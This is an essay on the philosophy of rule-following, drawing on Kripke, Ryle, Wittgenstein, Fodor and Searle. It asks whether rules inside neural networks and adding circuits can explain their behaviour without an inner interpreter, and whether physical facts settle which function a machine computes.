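# Can a neural network's internal rules explain its behaviour without an inner agent?

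## The question and the terms it needs

People in philosophy, linguistics and computer science often explain what a system does by citing a rule inside it. For example, they say that an English speaker who has just met the verb "blick" produces "blicked" because she has the rule for the regular past tense. A spreadsheet shows the right total because its software adds the column. Such explanations face two old doubts. First, a rule seems to need someone to understand and apply it, so the explanation may assume an inner agent, or homunculus, meaning a part of the system that reads rules as a person would. Second, the facts about a system may fit several different rules equally well. Both doubts are stronger for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, because nobody writes their rules into them and their behaviour often matches a rule only approximately.

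If a box with a keypad and a display has answered thousands of additions without an error, "it adds" is a true description of its record. Whether "it adds" also explains why the box showed 85 when someone typed 47 + 38 depends on what is inside the box.

The box might be a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers. In that case, the display showed 85 because someone had put 85 in that cell. Changing the cell would make that one answer wrong and leave the others right, and a pair missing from the table would get no answer. Or the box might hold a mechanism that works through the digits and carries. Breaking the carrying part would then make every sum that needs a carry go wrong. For a table, "it adds" only summarises the entries, but for the carrying mechanism it begins to explain why the answers came out as they did, and it supports predictions about sums that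 nobody has tried.

Clever Hans, a horse in Germany a little over a century ago, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinders, and with and without his handler, and found that he succeeded when the person asking knew the answer, because he was reading small unintended cues. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, compares this case with a study in which Microsoft researchers inferred intelligence in the language model GPT-4 from its replies to prompts. Varied tests of behaviour were enough to expose Hans, but they would not expose a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a sensible reply for every possible turn of a conversation. Such a machine could pass any test of its replies, so Grzankowski concludes that researchers have to look at how a system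 does a task as well as at its output. His subject is intelligence rather than addition, but the same lesson applies to the box.

### Three relations to a rule

A system fits a rule when it behaves as the rule describes, whatever produces the behaviour. This is the weakest relation a system can have to a rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrated it with two Danish schools, one teaching English from an old grammar on the Latin model and the other from a streamlined modern one. He supposed that the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars then fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. The grammars also fit native speakers of English without guiding them, leaving aside what those speakers half remember from school.

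It takes little for behaviour to fit a rule. Even a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, describe someone walking silently through a cemetery. An onlooker can state a rule of reverence that the walker's behaviour fits, but the walker may simply have a sore throat and may never have heard of the rule. They apply the same point to neural networks. An observer's ability to put a rule into words is no evidence that the rule structures what the network does.

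A system has a stronger relation to a rule when it consults the rule explicitly, storing it in symbols and looking it up. A schoolboy does this when he recites his grammar to himself, and so does a conventional computer when it fetches the next instruction of a program. A system may be unable to report a rule that it stores and uses in this way. Many theorists of language have viewed speakers like this, although few speakers could write down the grammar of their language. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Robert Matthews's name for this position, the "Received View", on which knowing a language means having an explicit internal representation of its grammar.

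The case that matters most for networks lies between fitting a rule and consulting one. Old mechanical adding machines have a row of wheels, each with ten positions, and when a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a tooth on it pushes the next wheel on by one. The rule "carry one" is not written anywhere in the machine, but the same kind of part does the carrying every time. This is a tacit rule, one that is built into how a system processes its inputs but not stated anywhere in it. Whether people have tacit knowledge of grammar in a similar sense is a separate, long-running dispute.

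Quine distrusted this middle ground, which he found in the linguistics of Noam Chomsky. Two grammars can allow the same sentences but divide the string ABC differently, one into AB and C, the other into A and BC. Quine asked what would make one division the real one for speakers who can state neither. Asking the speakers doesn't help, he pointed out, because nobody has yet said what the question means. He allowed that speakers might be disposed to accept certain inferences or rewordings and refuse others, and that those dispositions could favour one grammar. He used "guiding" only for rules that the speaker knows and can state, but a wider sense is more useful for machines. In this sense, a rule guides a system when the system behaves as the rule describes because something inside it has the structure that the rule describes. That structure may be a stored sentence or a toothed wheel.

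Guidance in the wider sense is a structural fact, and the table and the toothed wheels differ in this respect. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports on artificial agents that developed a shared signalling system through reward-based training. It holds that whether the agents "follow" a rule or merely "accord with" it depends on one's philosophical commitments, because the structural facts are the same either way. That may be right if "follow" implies understanding or answering to a norm, but not if it means only guidance in the wider sense.

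The question of whether internal rules can explain behaviour without an inner agent divides into three. The first is whether something in the system must understand the rule. If so, it would seem to need further rules for reading that rule, which threatens a regress. The second is whether the facts about the system pick out one rule. Saul Kripke's invented function "quus", which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses to challenge language models, gives the same answers as "plus" on every sum tried so far but different answers on some later ones. The third is whether either answer changes when the system is a neural network.

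### One function, several procedures

"Rule" can mean the function a device computes or the procedure by which it computes it. The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), illustrated the distinction with a cash register. His computational level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The order of the goods should not change the bill, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Conditions like these define addition, so the register should add. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes from the prices to the total. The implementation level describes the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a more recent example, in which one algorithm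 runs in Python on a laptop, in another programming language on a PC, or in the hands of a person sorting index cards.

Several algorithms can usually compute the same function. To add 47 + 38, column addition starts with 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then computes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and arrives at 85. Counting up starts at 47 and takes 38 steps of one. Both methods give the same answers when they run properly, so answers alone cannot show which one was used, but timing and errors can. Counting up takes longer as the number being added grows, while column addition takes longer only as the numbers gain digits. A lost carry in column addition gives 75, while a skipped step in counting up gives 84. Marr gave weight to this kind of evidence because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of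 how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, largely because of experiments on human perception, but kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

When people's judgments agree with logic, they may not be applying rules of inference in their heads. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, warn that logic may correctly describe the problem people are solving, while the mechanism that solves it only approximates logic and contains nothing like a rule of inference. On that view, the symbolic rule still helps to explain the behaviour at the computational level, but it does not describe the steps that produce it.

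### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, usually arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each link has a number called its weight, and each unit has a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its link, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if activations of 2 and 3 arrive over links with weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and this function gives an activation of 0. In a finished network, the weights stay the same while the activations are recomputed for each input.

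Training sets the weights by correcting errors. A training program feeds the network an input, compares the output with the one it should have given, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. After very many corrections the outputs are mostly right, though nobody has written a procedure for producing them. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) contrast older symbolic programs, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, with language models, whose algorithms come from training and are often opaque, with no obvious location in the network.

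Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Most are transformers, which are distinguished by their use of attention. At each position in the text, an attention head uses the activations to compute how much weight to give each earlier position, then brings in information from those positions according to the weights. Heads can specialise. Griffiths and colleagues describe work on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where some heads detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the output. Researchers use the term circuit for a group of components like this, which they claim produces a given behaviour by itself. The circuit in this example stops working when the syntax changes slightly.

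Correlation is not enough to support a claim of that kind, because an activation may rise whenever a sum needs a carry and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers therefore intervene by changing an activation or a weight and observing what happens to the output. In activation patching, which Ku and colleagues count among the main methods, the experimenter records an activation while the network processes one input and substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the network processes another. Suppose a group of activations in a network that adds seems to represent a carry. The experimenter records them during 47 + 38, which needs a carry, and inserts them during 41 + 38, which does not. If the network uses those activations as column addition uses the carry, the answer should change from 79 to 89. A network that counted up would have no single value that serves as the carry,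 so the same substitution should not have that effect.

Real networks are seldom so tidy, even in their outputs. Ku and colleagues report tests in which GPT-4, an old model now, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A counting procedure would not favour round numbers. The description "it counts" fits most of the answers when the correct number is 30 but few when it is 29, and the exceptions suggest that something besides counting helped to produce the answers.

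### Determinate and known

A claim about a system is determinate when the facts about the system fit that claim and none of its rivals, and indeterminate when they also fit a rival. This always depends on the level of description. The box's inputs and outputs alone might settle that it computes addition, but not the steps it uses. Facts about its wheels and teeth may also settle that it carries digits. Choosing a level takes some care with neural networks because, as Ku and colleagues note, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The same activations can look like steps in a procedure or like the machinery that carries it out.

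A fact can also be determinate without being known. If the box burns before anyone opens it, nobody will ever find out whether it carried or looked its answers up, but it still did one or the other. Outsiders are in a milder version of this position with commercial language models whose weights the companies keep private. They lack evidence, but the weights exist and have definite values.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a shortage of evidence that there was no fact to find. That conclusion can sometimes be argued for, but only with a premise about which facts exist. George (2004) identifies the premise in Quine's case. Quine held that the way people use a language does not fix a unique translation of it. He could add that nothing else fixes one because he thought there were no facts about meaning beyond use. Someone who thinks that meaning lies behind use and guides it can accept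 the first claim and reject the second. For a machine, the corresponding premise would be that there are no facts about its rule beyond its answers, which is hard to believe when we can open the machine and look inside.

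## Whether a rule inside a system needs someone to read it

Someone who finds a rule inside a machine may still ask what applies it. If the answer has to be another part that understands the rule, the same question comes up about that part, and so on. Philosophers call this an infinite regress, and several well-known arguments about rules take this form. Each depends on a premise about what applying a rule involves, so it applies to machines only if that premise is true of them.

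### Three regress arguments

The earliest example is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a puzzle about a proof in Euclid. Premise A says that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B says that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. When Achilles asks him to grant C, he does, but he can accept all three premises and still doubt D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants D as well, which brings up E, and some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps.

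The regress comes from the assumption that nobody has to accept a conclusion until they have accepted, as a further premise, that it follows. Adding that premise makes a longer argument, which then needs another premise stating that its conclusion follows. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, that Carroll received no response to it in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

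Half a century later, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) retold the story in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, with a slow pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this but still can't see why the conclusion follows. Ryle's diagnosis was that the pupil lacks the ability to move from some accepted facts to others, and no extra fact will give it to him. The same is true of a simple reasoning program. Suppose its memory holds "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", and it has a procedure that adds the second half of an "if" statement whenever it finds the first half. The program will add "the street is wet". If a programmer deletes the procedure, adding more "if" statements won't make the program conclude anything.

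Ryle (1949) extended the argument from logic to everything that people do intelligently. In *The Concept of Mind*, he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the doctrine that to act intelligently is first to consider a suitable rule and then to follow it. On this doctrine, a chef has to recite his recipes to himself before he can cook. But people can consider rules well or badly. If the chef considers his recipe intelligently, by the same doctrine he must already have considered how to consider it, and so on without end. Ryle found the difficulty both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A man about to swim out to save someone has to think of a moral maxim rather than a recipe, and a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's strategic principles still has to judge how they apply to the battle in front of him.

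Ryle's regress argument starts from the premise that an act gets all its intelligence from an earlier act of considering a rule. His 1946 paper compares this to a world where people can get money only by borrowing it. If nobody had any to start with, nobody could lend any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that by "knowing that", Ryle meant considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide what one does. His regress therefore does not rule out a system in which rules operate without anyone considering them.

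Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general problem in sections 198 to 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A walker could read the arrow on a signpost as pointing towards its tip or its tail. Someone could add a note saying that the tip shows the way, but the note is another sign that the walker could misread. The same problem arises if the rule is inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's discussion of the idea that a competent adder has a general instruction "engraved on my mind as on a slate". The adder could interpret that instruction in a nonstandard way, just as they could the plus sign.

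This regress depends on the premise that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, that is, replacing one expression of the rule with another. Wittgenstein rejected the premise. He wrote that there has to be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people do when they follow the rule or break it. John McDowell, in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), takes this rejection to be the lesson of the passage, whereas Kripke finds in the passage a sceptical argument that no fact settles what anyone means. For McDowell, people can simply go where a signpost points because they have grown up with the custom of using signposts. The custom makes one direction right and the other wrong, so he also denies that following a rule rests on nothing but habit. *Ryle's Error* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that we still need to know what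 acting in accordance with a rule amounts to.

### Instructions and the little men who carry them out

McDowell's way of stopping the regress does not obviously help with machines, because they have not grown up with any customs. Philosophers who favour mechanical explanations of the mind stop it with a process that needs no understanding. Jerry Fodor's *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968) introduced the idea with a deliberately silly theory of how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head keeps a library. When someone wants to tie her shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and pushes a button on a control panel. In a fuller version, he calls a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace and flex the fingers of the left hand.

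Fodor defended the theory against the objection that it is hopeless because the little man seems to do everything. He replied that the theory explains behaviour through the instructions, which break the larger task into smaller ones. He called the little man a "representative pro tem", a stand-in for whatever mechanisms apply the information, and admitted that he knew of no correct theory of those mechanisms. Such a theory would replace the little man with further instructions, and those with simpler ones, until it reached elementary operations, which the system performs because of how it is built, without consulting anything.

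Ryle had already tried to block this move in his 1946 paper, where he dismissed as a "shuffle" the suggestion that people who have never studied logic know its formulas implicitly. He objected that a fool could have all that implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. This is a good objection to a store of tacit sentences that someone must consult. It has less force against elementary operations, because a system that has the instruction for one needs nothing more to carry it out. Fodor also denied that doing something well requires a second set of instructions. A person who speaks Latin well does the same thing as a person who merely speaks it, only better, so there is no separate activity that needs its own instructions. Ryle could have accepted this point, since he had argued that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner rather than doing two things.

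Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining an ability by knowledge that the agent cannot consciously access. They name Daniel Dennett and William Lycan among those who developed the idea. Dennett divides a clever agent into a team of less clever ones with narrower jobs, and keeps dividing until each job is so simple that a machine can do it. The theorist has then, in Dennett's word, "discharged" the little men.

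In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor calls this programme homuncular functionalism and identifies three conditions that it places on an explanation. The parts must have different abilities from the whole, those abilities must be simpler, and the division must continue until it reaches parts with no intelligence. As she notes, the name is slightly misleading. The original homunculi were fully formed miniature people, which thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition placed inside the embryo to explain where adults come from, and Dennett's conditions rule out such miniatures.

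### Adding two binary digits

Computers contain a circuit small enough to take apart completely in this way. It adds two bits, or binary digits, each 0 or 1. The answer needs two bits because 1 + 1 is 2, which is 10 in binary. Engineers call the left bit the carry and the right bit the sum. The circuit has two gates, which both receive the same two inputs. An AND gate produces the carry, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate produces the sum, outputting 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

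| First input | Second input | Carry (AND) | Sum (XOR) | Answer in ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An AND gate and an XOR gate can add two binary digits because of how they are connected, although neither gate adds by itself and no part of either understands addition. Two switches in a row on one wire make an AND gate, because current gets through only if both are closed. A bank could use the same arrangement for a vault that opens when two people turn their keys. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works as an XOR gate if the electrician wires it so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up.

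A second pair of gates and an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, let the circuit also take in a carry from the column to its right. A row of eight such circuits adds any two numbers from 0 to 255 by column addition, with a tacit rule for carrying. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the right-hand column adds 1 and 1, giving 0 with a carry of 1. The next column adds 1, 0 and the carry, again giving 0 with a carry of 1. The answer is 100, or 4.

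Explicit rules can also work without a reader. When a processor fetches an instruction to add, the instruction's bits open some gates and close others, so that two numbers reach the adding circuit. Fetching the stored rule and carrying it out are both mechanical steps, and no part of the processor has to understand that the bits mean "add".

The regresses rest on premises that are false of this machine. The AND gate produces a carry from 1 and 1 without anyone first adding a statement that 1 and 1 produce a carry, so Achilles would have nothing to write down. The gates also need no prior act of intelligent planning each time they operate, and they do not interpret their inputs by exchanging them for other signs. An engineer thought about addition when designing the circuit, which explains how it came to exist, but the circuit runs without an engineer inside it.

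### Following a rule and behaving as if

John Searle, in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), denied that computers follow rules in the sense that people do. When a person follows a rule, he argued, its meaning helps to produce what she does. A visitor to Britain keeps to the left because she understands what the rule of the road requires. A computer goes through the steps its program determines, so it only behaves as if it were following rules, and we speak metaphorically when we say that it is. Ryle had made a similar distinction using a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks perfectly. Both meet a standard without applying it, and we credit the intelligence to the people who regulated the clock and trained the seal.

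Searle is right that the adding circuit does not grasp what addition requires. But "as if" is too coarse to explain what the circuit does, since a lookup table would also behave as if it followed the rules of addition. The row of eight adders has a carrying mechanism, which the table lacks. As the carrying rule predicts, cutting the wire that takes the carry from the third column to the fourth makes every sum that needs that carry 8 too low and leaves the rest correct.

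Searle could accept all this and still reserve the word "follow" for cases that involve understanding. The explanation of the circuit's answers doesn't depend on that word. The word matters more in discussions of reasoning, where philosophers such as Paul Boghossian hold that a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion.

Searle's second argument, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), challenges Dennett's strategy of dividing an agent into simpler ones until each only has to tell 0 from 1. Searle objected that a physical circuit contains only voltages, which count as zeros and ones because someone assigns those values to them. If so, Dennett's division leaves out one agent, the observer who assigns the values. This is a serious objection to the claim that physics alone makes the circuit an adder. But the voltages change in the same way whether or not anyone assigns numbers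 to them, so the circuit needs an observer to describe what it computes, not a reader whose understanding produces the output.

### Parts that do what the whole does

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the vocabulary of such explanations. They argue that people remember, decide and follow rules, and that it makes no sense to apply these words to a part of a person, such as the brain. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". According to Figdor, Dennett replied that the words have a weaker meaning when theorists apply them to parts, and that a part has only a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of the ability.

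The adding circuit does not require this answer, because its gates can be described without psychological words. Bennett and Hacker's charge would apply to someone who said that the AND gate "notices" that both inputs are 1, but that person could instead say that the gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The charge is harder to deal with when researchers cannot replace the psychological word so easily.

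Figdor rejects both the charge and Dennett's way of escaping it. She notes that scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts without making the explanation empty. A planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Psychologists and neuroscientists do the same with psychological activities. In their 1981 model of learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto ascribed anticipation and prediction to whole animals, and they suggested that the model might also apply to groups of neurons. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it in a simulation of neural activity. A defender of Dennett could insist that the neurons do not really predict anything. Figdor replies that if the defender says this every time, no discovery could count against Dennett's theory.

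Figdor grants that minds seem more mysterious than rotation, but she does not think dividing them into ever stupider parts removes the mystery. Rotation is unmysterious because we are familiar with it and can use equations to determine when something is rotating. Psychologists have begun to develop equations of this kind. In the drift-diffusion model of simple choices, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the subject then responds. A person deciding whether a blurred picture contains a house or a face makes more mistakes when asked for speed and takes longer when asked for accuracy, and the model captures this trade-off. Other researchers have used it to test whether a genetic flaw affects fruit flies' decisions. Figdor thinks experiments should determine whether the model also fits some part of a brain. If it does, scientists can then ask how that part works, so an explanation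 that attributes the same ability to a part is incomplete but not circular.

The row of eight adders supports her on this point. It adds large numbers because its parts add single digits, and although whole and part share an ability, we learn something new from how the parts are wired together. However, her argument does not rescue the intellectualist legend. A part can share the whole's ability without harm when a mechanism explains how the part has it. Ryle's regress arises when a theory requires every intelligent act to have another behind it, because then no mechanism can end the series. Homunculi are therefore less of a danger than Dennett's conditions suggest. A theory may put an adder inside an adder, as long as it does not require a further adder for all adding.

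A rule can operate in a machine without anyone reading it, but it is harder to say which rule is operating. Raleigh discusses this difficulty in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, using Wittgenstein's examples. One is the pianola, a piano that plays itself from holes in a paper roll. Nobody has to read the roll, but a pianola in poor repair will turn the same holes into bangs and hisses. We can say that the holes stand for notes only if we already know which condition of the machine is the right one, and we cannot learn that from its causal workings.

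The one-bit adder has the same problem if its AND gate always outputs 0. It then gives 0 for 1 + 1 and the right answer for the other three sums. If an engineer built it to add, it is broken, but an identical circuit installed to detect whether two switches are in different positions would be working correctly. Kripke's sceptic raises the same doubt about a calculator that has never given a wrong answer.

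## Whether a machine's physical states settle which function it computes

Kripke raised the doubt about people before he raised it about machines. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagined someone who has done many sums, all with numbers below 57, and now has to add 68 and 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because she has always meant quus by it. The quus of two numbers is their sum when both are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so 20 quus 30 is 50 and 68 quus 57 is 5.

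The number 57 is only an example. Everyone has a largest number they have ever added, and the sceptic can put the change just above it. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but it does not contradict itself, so some fact about her ought to show that it is false. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the sceptic lets her look for that fact with a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find anything that makes "plus" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists, and so her rule is indeterminate, not just unknown.

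### Past answers, instructions and dispositions

Her past answers do not help, because plus and quus agree on every sum she has done. She may reply that she learned a method and never relied on examples. For instance, she adds two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting the result. Kripke's sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is to count in the usual way unless one of the heaps held 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Her appeal to a method therefore leads into the regress of interpretations.

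A better reply appeals to what she would say if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and she may likewise have been disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. If to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums, that disposition would rule out the original version of quus. Kripke had three objections to this theory.

One problem is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so the sceptic redefines quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way, so she could have dispositions about sums she will never reach. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could arrive there unchanged, whereas she would need something like a brain the size of the universe. She might also beat Magnus Carlsen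 at chess with that brain, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to win the world championship.

People also make regular mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions settle what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Kripke also objects that a list of what someone would answer leaves out what they should answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind, but regular mistakes are a problem for the dispositional theory either way.

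### Machines that break down

Kripke argued that a machine is in no better position than a person, even though anyone can open it and look. He made the argument in a long footnote to his book, then at greater length in a 1984 lecture in Austria, which Burgess (2016) describes from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. He was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state, like a step in a program, is defined by what it does, whatever hardware carries it out. His argument covers any physical device, including a calculator.

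He began with memory, which is limited in every real device. This makes the device like a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store the carry. It cannot multiply numbers of every length, because longer numbers require it to store more. So "it gives the product of any two numbers" is false of every finite device.

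Describing the device instead as an imperfect copy of a Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory, still leaves open what makes it a multiplier. Real copies sometimes malfunction, and all of them eventually wear out. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product when the numbers are below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No device will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ.

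The obvious answer is that the machine would give the product if it did not malfunction or break down. Kripke's reply, which Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture, is that an object malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and physics does not describe what objects should do. Physics lets us determine only whether the machine is malfunctioning as a multiplier, or whether it is malfunctioning as a nultiplier. To choose between these standards, we must already know which of the two it is.

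Suppose the row of eight adders from the previous section overheats whenever all sixteen inputs are 1, and its output drops to 0. It then fails as an adder, because it gives the wrong answer for 255 + 255. But it perfectly computes another function, which gives 0 for that pair and the sum for every other pair, and the overheating is part of how it does so.

Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) presents the argument as a problem of circularity. To find out which function a machine computes, we must idealise its behaviour by setting aside the outputs that come from breakdowns, but we can identify those outputs only if we already know the function. His *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018) extends the argument from minds to physical computers in general, and concludes that we may never know just what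 computers are.

### Stating the normal conditions

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing needs only a small, natural extension to avoid the circularity. With this extension, a machine computes the function that it would compute under stated normal conditions. For the row of adders, the conditions might be a temperature between 0 and 70 degrees, a steady power supply and enough time for the voltages to settle. None of these refers to addition, so anyone can check them without knowing what the circuit is for. When the circuit overheats and outputs 0 for 255 + 255, it is outside these conditions, so that output has no bearing on which function it computes.

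Whether this works depends on how we choose the conditions. Suppose a second row of adders left the factory without its carry wires. At the right temperature and with a steady power supply, it makes the same mistake in binary that the man who forgets to carry makes in decimal. It gives 0 for 1 + 1 and 4 for 3 + 7. If the conditions cover only temperature and power, this circuit correctly computes addition without carrying. To call it broken, we have to add the condition that all the carry wires are in place, and we get that condition from a diagram of an adder.

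Jared Warren has proposed a similar theory for people. It says that someone means addition if she reliably gives sums in normal conditions, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that she could be all of these and still mean a function like quus, but keep giving sums by mistake. The theory can exclude this only if "normal" includes meaning addition, which makes it circular again.

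Stabler's reply therefore shows that once someone has stated the conditions, it is an objective fact what the machine would do under them, just as it is an objective fact what a glass would do if it fell. But the reply does not explain why doing that is correct. A neural network's normal conditions are easy to state: the hardware carries out the multiplications and additions that the weights call for, and no faulty chip changes any of the numbers. Meeting these conditions does nothing to make the network's answers correct. If it gets one sum in a hundred wrong under them, it is computing, without any error, a function that differs from addition on those sums. We need another standard to call those answers mistakes.

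### Where a standard could come from

For ordinary machines, the standard comes from the people who made them. Kripke remarked that we overlook the problem because we never deal with a computer that just fell from the sky. The engineers meant the row of adders to add, so the missing wires are a defect. But the sceptic can reinterpret the engineers' word "add" too. Appealing to the engineers' intentions still works for calculators if we assume that people mean what they seem to mean. It can't explain how people mean anything, since no engineer designed the brain. Buechner also considers letting a computer's users stipulate what it computes, but he leaves open which users have that authority.

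Designers' intentions settle less for a trained network. The engineers chose the data and wrote the training program, but they did not write the weights. If they want the network to give true answers, they can call 75 a mistake for 47 + 38. But that standard applies only to the output, not to how the network produces it, so nothing inside the network counts as a defect in the way a missing carry wire does.

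Natural selection might supply a standard without a designer. Burgess doubts this. On his reading of Darwin, we can say that hearts pump blood, but not that pumping blood is what they are for. Ruth Millikan and others disagree. On their view, the function of a part is whatever its predecessors did that explains why parts of that kind survived, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. But even if our ancestors survived partly because they could count, they only ever counted finitely many things. Quounting would have served them equally well if it differed from counting only at numbers they never reached, so their history alone does not favour counting.

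Training resembles selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that reduce the error. Unlike evolution, it has an explicit formula for the error. This training objective is a natural candidate for the standard we are looking for, but training applies it only to a finite set of examples. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) describes an image classifier that confused wolves with snow because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. On those photographs, a wolf detector and a snow detector get the same score. The snow detector's failure to recognise a wolf on grass counts as an error only if the objective also covers photographs outside the training set, and then something other than the training set must determine the right label.

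Engineers often treat the training examples as a sample from a larger distribution, and their objective is low error on all of it. If the training sums came from a program that can add any two numbers, the program also gives the right answers to new sums. But the program runs on a machine, and we can ask Kripke's question about that machine. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* makes the related objection that nothing in the sample justifies assuming that cases outside it have the same distribution.

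Language models add a further complication because their main training objective rewards predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. After a page of homework by a child who forgets to carry, the most likely continuation of "47 + 38 =" may be 75. A model that writes 75 there meets its training objective but gets the sum wrong. Later stages of training often reward correct answers instead, so one network can have several objectives that conflict over the same output.

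Perhaps the standard is the simplest function that fits the examples. David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, independently of us, and that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Burgess compares this to a crystal that splits along its own planes when tapped, and admits that he can only stare at the idea in disbelief. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The standard may also pick the wrong function for a trained network, since the simplest function that fits the wolf photographs may well detect snow rather than wolves.

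### What other people would accept

Kripke answered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about a person taken alone makes her mean plus. We say that she means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes look like slips in our procedure. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not look like such a slip. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, takes a more realist view of what communities provide. People who learn from one another and act together can recognise that if they disagree about a case, at least one of them is not operating properly. They can then look for the cause, such as bad light or inattention.

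This gives a usable standard for a calculator or a language model. When its answer differs from ours, we check both, and sometimes find that we made the mistake. The community has also done only finitely many sums, so its agreement does not cover the numbers that no one will ever add. Kripke was describing when we are entitled to say that someone means plus. He had given up looking for a fact that covers every case, and did not claim that agreement does.

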